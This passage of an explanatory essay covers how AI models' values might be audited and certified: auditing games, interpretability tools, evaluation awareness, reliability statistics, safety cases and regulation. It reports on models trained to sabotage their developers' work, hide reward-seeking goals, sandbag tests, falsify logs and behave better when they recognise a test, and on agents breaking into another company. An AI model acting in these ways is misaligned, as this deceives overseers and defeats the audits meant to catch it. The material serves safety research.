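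*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of these games, which Marks and colleagues organised in 2025. The model had learned to pursue high reward in ways its developers did not intend, and further training had taught it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which a model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to withhold as an assistant. In a separate game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

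Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a game that tested Anthropic's audits. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of the company's internal work. They instructed it to sabotage that work, collected its responses, deleted the instructions and the reasoning, and trained new models on what was left. This produced three saboteurs, which sometimes deleted data or damaged code when working for Anthropic. One was also trained on invented documents that gave it a motive. The game also included two harmless models.

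Petri, an automated auditor, generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He labelled them all correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but these had little effect on averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A certificate based on an average could likewise hide the few conversations that matter most.

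The game was fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. It was also small, so an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear two of them a quarter of the time. Bowman also knows Anthropic's models and methods well, so an outsider might have done worse in two hours.

### How planted goals differ from natural ones

Researchers usually plant a goal by training the model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of training changes a small and interpretable part of the model, which may make the goal easier to find than one that emerged gradually. A stroke assistant, for example, might come to favour adherence through thousands of slightly higher scores for reassuring answers, none suspicious on its own. The organisers can also check an auditor's answer against a short description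 of the planted goal, whereas a natural goal may be a mixture of habits that no single sentence describes.

Planted goals could also be harder to find in some respects, because researchers often train the models to deny having them. The detection rate in an auditing game may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real audits.

How researchers plant a goal also matters. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. They wrote matched questions with and without the patient's sex, age or race, and kept only models that gave the biased answer often when the relevant detail was present and rarely when it was absent, so they could be confident that the detail was causing the answer.

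They then had an AI auditor investigate the 163 models that met this standard. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. It also did better when a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought (a correlation of 0.79).

The results varied with how much of their general ability the models had kept, but not in a consistent direction. Among models with the racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among models with the gender bias, those that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less through one interpretability tool. These are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them. Wang and colleagues also re-examined models from an earlier project, whose training had taught them to answer only yes or no. One of them gave no explanation when asked for its reasons, which would hinder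 any auditor who relies on conversation. These findings are a good reason to measure an audit's success on several kinds of planted model.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, so researchers have to work out what they represent. This work is called interpretability.

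A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. Suppose two activations tend to be 3 and 1 when a model writes something true, and 1 and 3 when it writes something false. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first would usually give 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Real probes multiply each of thousands of activations by a weight and add the results.

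A probe may learn the wrong distinction. If all the false statements in its training set are about money, it may detect the topic of money instead of falsehood. The information it finds may also have no effect on what the model does. Researchers can check this by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which probes detected a Llama model's recognition that it was being tested, and other experiments in which changing activations linked to such recognition altered models' behaviour on safety tests.

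Researchers need to know what they are looking for to build a probe, so a sparse autoencoder is more useful when they don't. This is a second neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, such as legal language or praise, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

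In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, an AI auditor had to discover that a model was biased against regulating AI. The auditor succeeded in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about policy. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

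Feature labels usually describe topics, not aims. A feature for AI regulation would probably be active whether a model supported or opposed regulation, so the auditor still had to talk to the model to find out its position.

Other tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It helped the auditor find the bias against regulation in 14 of 16 attempts. Like any language model, however, it could produce descriptions that are fluent but wrong, so an auditor has to check them as they would any other lead.

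### Putting internal states into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens. This tool turns a model's internal state into a short list of words that the state tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers measure how a tiny change in that layer's activations would affect the last layer, at the same point in the text and at every later point. They then average these effects over 1,000 prompts. The lens is a table of numbers, J, the average of ∂h_final/∂h, where h is the activations at the chosen layer and h_final is those at the last. Multiplying h by J translates it into the form the last layer uses, and the model's normal output step then scores every word or word fragment.

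The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose a change raises the score of "danger" by 5 in one conversation, but lowers it by 2 in a second and by 3 in a third. The average effect is zero, so the word would not appear in the lens. The word would appear if the change raised its score by 2 or 3 in all three conversations.

The lens can reveal words that are in neither the input nor the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it did so, as well as words about thought and consciousness. In alignment tests, the lens revealed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model had written nothing of the kind. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these representations sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before.

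The researchers also used the lens on two models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to exploit biases in the reward models that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code.

The best evidence that the lens can help identify values comes from a training experiment. The researchers taught a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, which the training had not directly targeted. During those conversations, the lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honest". When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, most of the improvement disappeared, so the representations were influencing the behaviour.

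A word in the lens's output is only weak evidence of what a model values. "Manipulation" might appear because the model is planning to manipulate someone, because it has noticed that the user is doing so, or because it has considered the idea and rejected it. The lens also works best for concepts that a single token can express, and no single token means "never frighten a patient with one-sided facts". Readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tool as imperfect and incomplete, so an auditor should not be reassured by the absence of a worrying word.

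Wang and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they used the same lens on their biased medical models. For one question about an Asian patient, the lens showed the patient's race in one model along with "minimal" and "minimizing", which were a good clue to the preference for low doses. In another model with the same bias, it showed only the race. For now, the lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses, and for testing them by removing representations, than for listing a model's values.

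### Automated auditors

Human auditors are scarce, and a person who has learned what was hidden in a model can't audit it again without already knowing the answer. AI auditors can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. The first version of Anthropic's AI auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours in 2025, and *AuditBench* is a much larger test from 2026.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, encouraging users to become emotionally attached, and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best. It investigated each model 16 times with each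 set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools given to the auditor | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and "honesty steering", which alters activations to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many generated openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
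| Conversation and many generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools used only black-box methods, but they needed another model to generate the prompts. Without that help, the auditor never tried text completion in two-thirds of the attempts. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models but generally worsened results on the harder ones, partly because the auditor sometimes failed to use the evidence it had.

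Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% in the easiest group, but in the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group more closely resembles a future model with a goal its developers did not intend.

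These percentages measure how often the auditor's guesses included the right answer. The experiment could not measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a harmless model, because every model had a planted one. An auditor succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, so one that knew the list of behaviours and always named the same ten would succeed with 71% of the models without examining any of them. Haiku did not know the list, but its wrong guesses did not lower its score either.

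Audits can produce false alarms. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time pursuing them. The only public false-alarm result from 2026 appears to be from Anthropic's game, where Bowman accused neither of the two harmless models. Bowman was working with an automated auditor, so the false-alarm rate of an automated auditor working alone is still unknown.

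### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness could make these detection rates misleading. Li and colleagues tested how well 12 models distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

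This experiment measured whether models, when asked directly, could tell if a transcript was a test. A model may not consider that question unprompted, and it may not change its behaviour if it does.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) revisits the best-known figure from a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That part of the training rewarded problem-solving, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

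The rise is therefore evidence that a model can become more likely to mention alignment tests without any training on them. The 20.6% comes from an intermediate version of o3, on scenarios that researchers had designed to tempt it, so it doesn't show how often the released model suspected a test in its conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for broader reasoning about how someone might be grading or monitoring the model, and confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

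The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the September 2025 study, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a later experiment on open-weight models, in which the same kind of change had little or no effect. In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 wrote more and more about oversight during training but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

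A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that when OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell but situational awareness rose. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

Most reports of evaluation awareness count only what a model writes in its chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In a scenario where o3 could falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of attempts late in the problem-solving training to 0.7% in the released model. Written reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing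 down its reasoning about being graded.

An admission in a chain of thought is still useful evidence. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's game wrote that it had a hidden goal to sabotage the company, and the auditor could check this against the saboteur's actions. The lack of an admission is much weaker evidence, and it may be getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

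Auditors with white-box access can also try adjusting a model's activations so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which this worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently during tests. An auditor of a commercial model would not know in advance whether it had this problem, and would have to make sure that the adjustment had not itself caused any bad behaviour the audit found.

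### What an audit can establish

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful hidden goal. An audit that detects 58% of these goals, the best average in *AuditBench*, and never flags a harmless model would pass 942 models, of which 42 have the goal. A model that passes would have a 4.5% chance of having the goal, down from 10% before the audit. With a detection rate of 22%, the chance would be 8%, so a pass would be very weak evidence that a model is harmless.

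A positive result can be much stronger evidence, depending on how often the audit raises false alarms. If the audit with a 58% detection rate also wrongly flagged 10% of the 900 harmless models, it would produce 90 false positives and 58 true ones. Auditors can reduce this problem by following up each positive result. A model's confession is weak evidence without matching behaviour. But if the model repeatedly hides the bleeding risk from reluctant patients, and stops when auditors remove a particular cause, that is strong evidence of a bad goal whatever the initial false-alarm rate.

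Careful auditors make limited claims when they find nothing. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. This does not establish how risky those other models are. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded, partly from the company's alignment audits, that the risk from its models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The later game with the saboteurs supports relying on those audits to catch a model that sabotages openly, but it does not show that they would catch one that hides its intentions or behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

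*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that audits produce a restricted claim of this kind instead of a score. For the stroke assistant, auditors could use different methods to train several copies to hide the risk of bleeding, then report how many they caught along with the result for the real model. They would also need to report any signs that the real model had recognised the audit, since conversations in which it did may be weaker evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

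## How much evidence a certificate would need

Once a certifier has replaced "never" with a tolerated failure rate, a short calculation gives the number of tests needed to support it.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose the stroke assistant deceives the patient in a fraction p of conversations. Each test conversation then has a 1 − p chance of being free of deception, and n independent ones have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all being free of it. If p is one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 conversations will find no deception about 37% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a lower rate.

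To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean conversations, n, that an assistant with that failure rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. That means (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. After n clean conversations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

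The same rule works for failures per hour. Showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years.

The tester has to fix n in advance and count every attempt. An assistant that deceives one patient in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-conversation test, so if a developer submitted twenty equally bad versions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The tester also cannot dismiss a single failure as bad luck, because a test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim.

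### The precedent of aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before it failed. Testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

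Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even this leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement, as they quote it, excludes software faults. They concluded that no method existed for showing that complex software was this reliable.

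Language models are easier to test in one respect. A flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so it must respond correctly tens of thousands of times an hour. A stroke assistant might have a few conversations a week with each patient, and testers can run thousands of simulated ones at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that received one input a month, and took a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only about 16 days of testing to reach the same standard.

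They also point out that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct. If a nurse needed five minutes to check a transcript, 3 million transcripts would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. Testers would have to leave nearly all the checking to automatic graders, which also make mistakes.

### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. A tester might produce 3 million conversations by writing 30,000 situations and having a language model reword each one 100 times. If the assistant treats all 100 versions alike, the tester has effectively run only 30,000 tests, and the limit is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The audit of Anthropic's planted saboteurs used about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. If every transcript had been clean, the limit would have been 0.14% if the transcripts were independent,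 but 0.43% if those with the same starting instruction always turned out alike.

The tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict one site's failures from another's. Suppose the assistant deceives only patients who refuse their tablets, and only one in 1,000 of those. If such patients make up 1% of the tests but 10% of real users, the true failure rate is ten times the rate in the tests. A certifier could demand a separate limit for this group, but 3 million tests would include only 30,000 of these patients, so the tests could support a limit of only one in 10,000 for the patients most at risk.

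For a system that people have reasons to attack, a certifier needs to know how much effort a successful attack takes. Attackers don't choose prompts at random from ordinary use. Even if they did, and only one prompt in a million got past the safeguards, a program that tried a million prompts would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked. The attacker could then reuse it or post it online, and the original failure rate would no longer be a good estimate of how often the safeguards fail.

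Updates make old evidence less useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that trying to fix one fault can introduce another, possibly worse, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without trouble. If an assistant holds a million conversations a year and gets a new version every month, each version has about 83,000 conversations. Even if someone checked them all and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 28,000.

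Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause failures most often turn up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

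Grader errors increase the number of tests needed. If a grader misses 20% of failures at random, the tester needs 3/(0.8p) tests to exclude a failure rate of p, or 3.75 million tests for a rate of one in a million. But a grader's mistakes are rarely random. A grader whose definition of deception doesn't cover omissions will miss every deceptive omission, however many conversations it reads. False alarms also add work. If a grader wrongly flagged one honest conversation in 1,000, it would flag about 3,000 out of 3 million. Someone would have to read them all to find the real failures, of which there would be about three if the assistant fails once in a million conversations.

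### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness has a similar effect to a grader that misses failures. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and always behaves well in those, but fails in the rest at the rate p, as it does with real users. Each test then reveals a failure with probability (1 − a)p, so the tester needs 3/((1 − a)p) clean tests to exclude a failure rate of p.

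| Failure rate to exclude | No tests recognised | 90% recognised | 99% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million |

If the model recognises every test as a test, no number of tests is enough. The tester also has to know *a*, but cannot reliably infer it from the model's chain of thought.

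An average value of a can be badly misleading. A model might recognise only 10% of its tests, but these could include every test in which a lie would help it. According to the formula, about 3.3 million clean tests would exclude a failure rate of one in a million, but these tests could not reveal a single lie. The relevant fraction is the share of tests the model recognises among those in which it would otherwise misbehave. These may be the easiest to recognise because testers often design them to be tempting.

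### Combining weak evidence

Tests alone will rarely be enough, so a certifier needs a way to combine them with other evidence. One option is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

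A safety case for the stroke assistant would start with a claim, such as that the assistant deceives fewer than one patient in 10,000 about their treatment. Its authors would break this into smaller claims, perhaps that the assistant rarely tries to deceive, that a separate program blocks statements about drugs that don't come from approved text, and that nurses would notice most of what got through. Test results would support the first of these, a proof might support the second, and a trial with planted errors could show how much the nurses notice.

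Several checks together provide weaker evidence when the same weakness can defeat them all. Suppose a deceptive assistant has a 10% chance of getting past each of three checks. If the checks fail independently, these chances can be multiplied, and the assistant would get past all three once in 1,000 times. But suppose 5 percentage points of each 10% come from the chance that the assistant recognises when anyone is examining it, which would defeat all three checks at once. The chance of a false pass is then about 5%, fifty times higher, even though the assistant still has a 10% chance of getting past each check.

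To guard against bugs, software engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, then take a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three versions has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on an input, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult, and may all follow the same mistake in a specification.

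Testing can't settle whether very reliable checks are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds. AI evaluators should be similarly cautious about using several graders built from one underlying model, or from models with much the same training text.

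### How confident to be in the whole argument

A safety case usually concludes that the risk is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a decision-maker still doesn't know how likely this claim is to be true. The paper applies a framework called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot seriously help with cyberattacks. Assessors check that the reasoning is sound and complete, and express their belief in the main claim as a probability.

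For the stroke assistant, the argument from 3 million clean tests might depend on four assumptions. The assessors are 90% confident that the specification captures what patients mean by deception, 95% that the tests resemble real conversations, 95% that the graders work, and 80% that the model didn't behave better because it recognised the tests. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four are right is 65% (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8). If the assessors don't know how the assumptions are related, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 60% if no two assumptions ever fail together, and 80% if the first three fail only when the fourth does.

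These percentages are personal judgements, and another team might choose quite different ones. They are still useful because they show that 30 million tests would barely help, and that more work would help most on evaluation awareness, where the doubt is greatest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives finding where more work would help most as one of the main reasons to quantify confidence, along with knowing when a developer has done enough.

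Engineers can sometimes design a system so that its parts are easier to combine. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true chance that a system will fail, which is usually unknown, from the probability that an assessor should assign on the evidence. The right architecture lets the assessor calculate the second probability with simple arithmetic. A typical design pairs a complicated component with one so simple that it may have no faults.

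Suppose tests show that the assistant attempts a forbidden statement in at most one conversation in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the program checking its statements is perfect. Even if the program is flawed and blocks nothing, a forbidden statement gets through in at most one conversation in 10,000. The probability of a failure in any conversation is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. This takes 30,000 tests, whereas showing the same bound by testing alone would take 3 million. The calculation doesn't assume that the two components fail independently.

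The engineers' doubts about the two components still have to be unrelated. If the same people wrote the specification for both and did not rule out one-sided scares, the assistant could repeatedly frighten patients with approved sentences. The tests would not count this as a failure, and the program would not block it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, known as a safety case, before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and it takes place before anyone decides whether to release the model. The need was real, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

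*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The documentation would cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) contains the model, and how monitors would catch misbehaviour. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk independently, and the people running the training must respond. The chief scientist and the senior leaders responsible for research and safety can each veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. A run pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

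Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

The accounts of the proposal include no maximum failure rate. Its strength is more in the procedure, especially the dissent, because people who write an argument have trouble noticing what they left out. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but worries about relying on a list of risks.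 He doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process, with several layers of protection in case one fails. The layers help less if the same problem could defeat several of them. For example, a model that leaves its intentions out of its chain of thought might both pass an alignment test and escape a monitor.

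OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the reasoning could escape detection, a lack of known attempts would be much weaker evidence that there had been none.

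### What ordinary certification accepts

One objection is that few complex products meet the standard this arithmetic sets. Regulators often accept process evidence instead, such as records that engineers wrote down requirements, reviewed the code and tested each part. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation software standard DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Johnson and Butler recall in *Design for Validation* that the Airbus A320 was allowed to fly although the British regulator's head of avionics admitted that nobody could fully verify its software.

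The failure rate required to certify a chatbot should depend on the harm a failure would cause and on the alternative, so it need not always be as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. An assistant that misled one patient in 1,000 might likewise be better than rushed conversations at discharge, and 3,000 well-chosen tests without a failure could support the claim that it meets that rate.

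But process evidence is an uncertain substitute for the missing tests. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat other risks numerically, and in *Software Reliability and Dependability* they call for more rigour in using process evidence. Such evidence is probably even weaker for language models. An aviation engineer can trace a line of code to a written requirement, but nobody wrote a language model's weights or can say which requirement each one serves. Aircraft makers can also point to the long service of earlier products made by similar processes, while an AI developer may replace a model within months.

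Monitoring after release can make up for some of this. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed making reliable monitoring the first threshold developers must meet before they build more powerful systems. Monitoring works best when failures are visible and reversible. A plane crash is obvious, but a deceived patient may never find out. If monitors catch one deceptive conversation in ten, an average of nine will go unnoticed before the first detection. A hospital might accept that if it could then withdraw the assistant and contact the patients. If a single failure would be catastrophic, detection comes too late, so the certifier needs strong evidence before release.

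## What certification and audit schemes check now

Even strong evidence that an assistant is honest does not amount to a certificate. A hospital that buys the assistant also needs to know exactly which version passed, who tested it, and who is responsible if the testers were wrong. A formal certificate for the stroke assistant would need seven things:

1. A standard that defines what counts as deceiving a patient.
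2. An identified system, meaning one set of weights together with the instructions, filters and tools around it.
3. A qualified assessor with no stake in the result.
4. A test method with known error rates, for example one that catches 80% of deceptive assistants and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones.
5. A pass mark, fixed before the tests begin.
6. An expiry rule that covers updates as well as dates.
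7. Someone who is liable for mistakes.

Without the error rates, the hospital can't tell how much to trust a pass. Liability matters because an assessor who fails a client may lose that client. If the assessor faces no penalty for a false pass, the safest course is to be lenient.

No existing scheme has all seven, and none certifies a model's values. Most of them check how a company manages its work.

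### Standards for companies and designers

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and fix the problems it finds in its own audits. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. An outside certifier inspects records and interviews staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

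The maker of the stroke assistant could get this certificate by showing that it had considered the risk of misleading patients, put someone in charge of that risk and recorded what they did. The certifier would not have to check whether the assistant misleads anyone. The certificate covers a company's management system, not a model. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 and has released many models since.

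IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers, addresses the values of the people a system will affect rather than those of the system itself. Designers ask those people what they care about, rank the answers and turn them into requirements. For example, if stroke patients rank candour above reassurance, the designers could require the assistant to mention the risk of bleeding whenever it recommends a blood thinner. This helps with validation because it gives patients a say in the specification. It is less useful for verification, since a team could follow every step and still train a model that doesn't meet the requirement.

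IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, which certifies individual products against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A trained assessor reviews evidence supplied by the developer, so the assessment mainly covers documents and processes. Transparency overlaps with honesty, but a product can be open about how it works and still frighten patients by giving them one-sided facts.

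### European law

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must show that it manages risks, controls data quality, keeps records, allows for human oversight, and has made the system accurate and secure. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the provider usually has to choose the thresholds.

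Under the EU AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products carry out the assessment themselves. ISO/IEC calls the result a declaration, not a certificate. Some biometric systems need an outside body, and the Act as adopted in 2024 also requires one for products that already needed one, including many medical devices. Certificates from these bodies last up to five years for such products and up to four years for other systems, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

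Separate duties already apply to general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document each model. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also evaluate them, try to provoke bad behaviour, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

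These duties come closer to examining values than the conformity assessment does. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists misalignment with human values and a tendency to deceive as possible sources of risk. But the code sets no common test for either, and a developer that meets its duties doesn't receive a certificate.

### State audit laws in America

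Illinois's SB 315 was the first US state law to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the companies it covers to file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes covered later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

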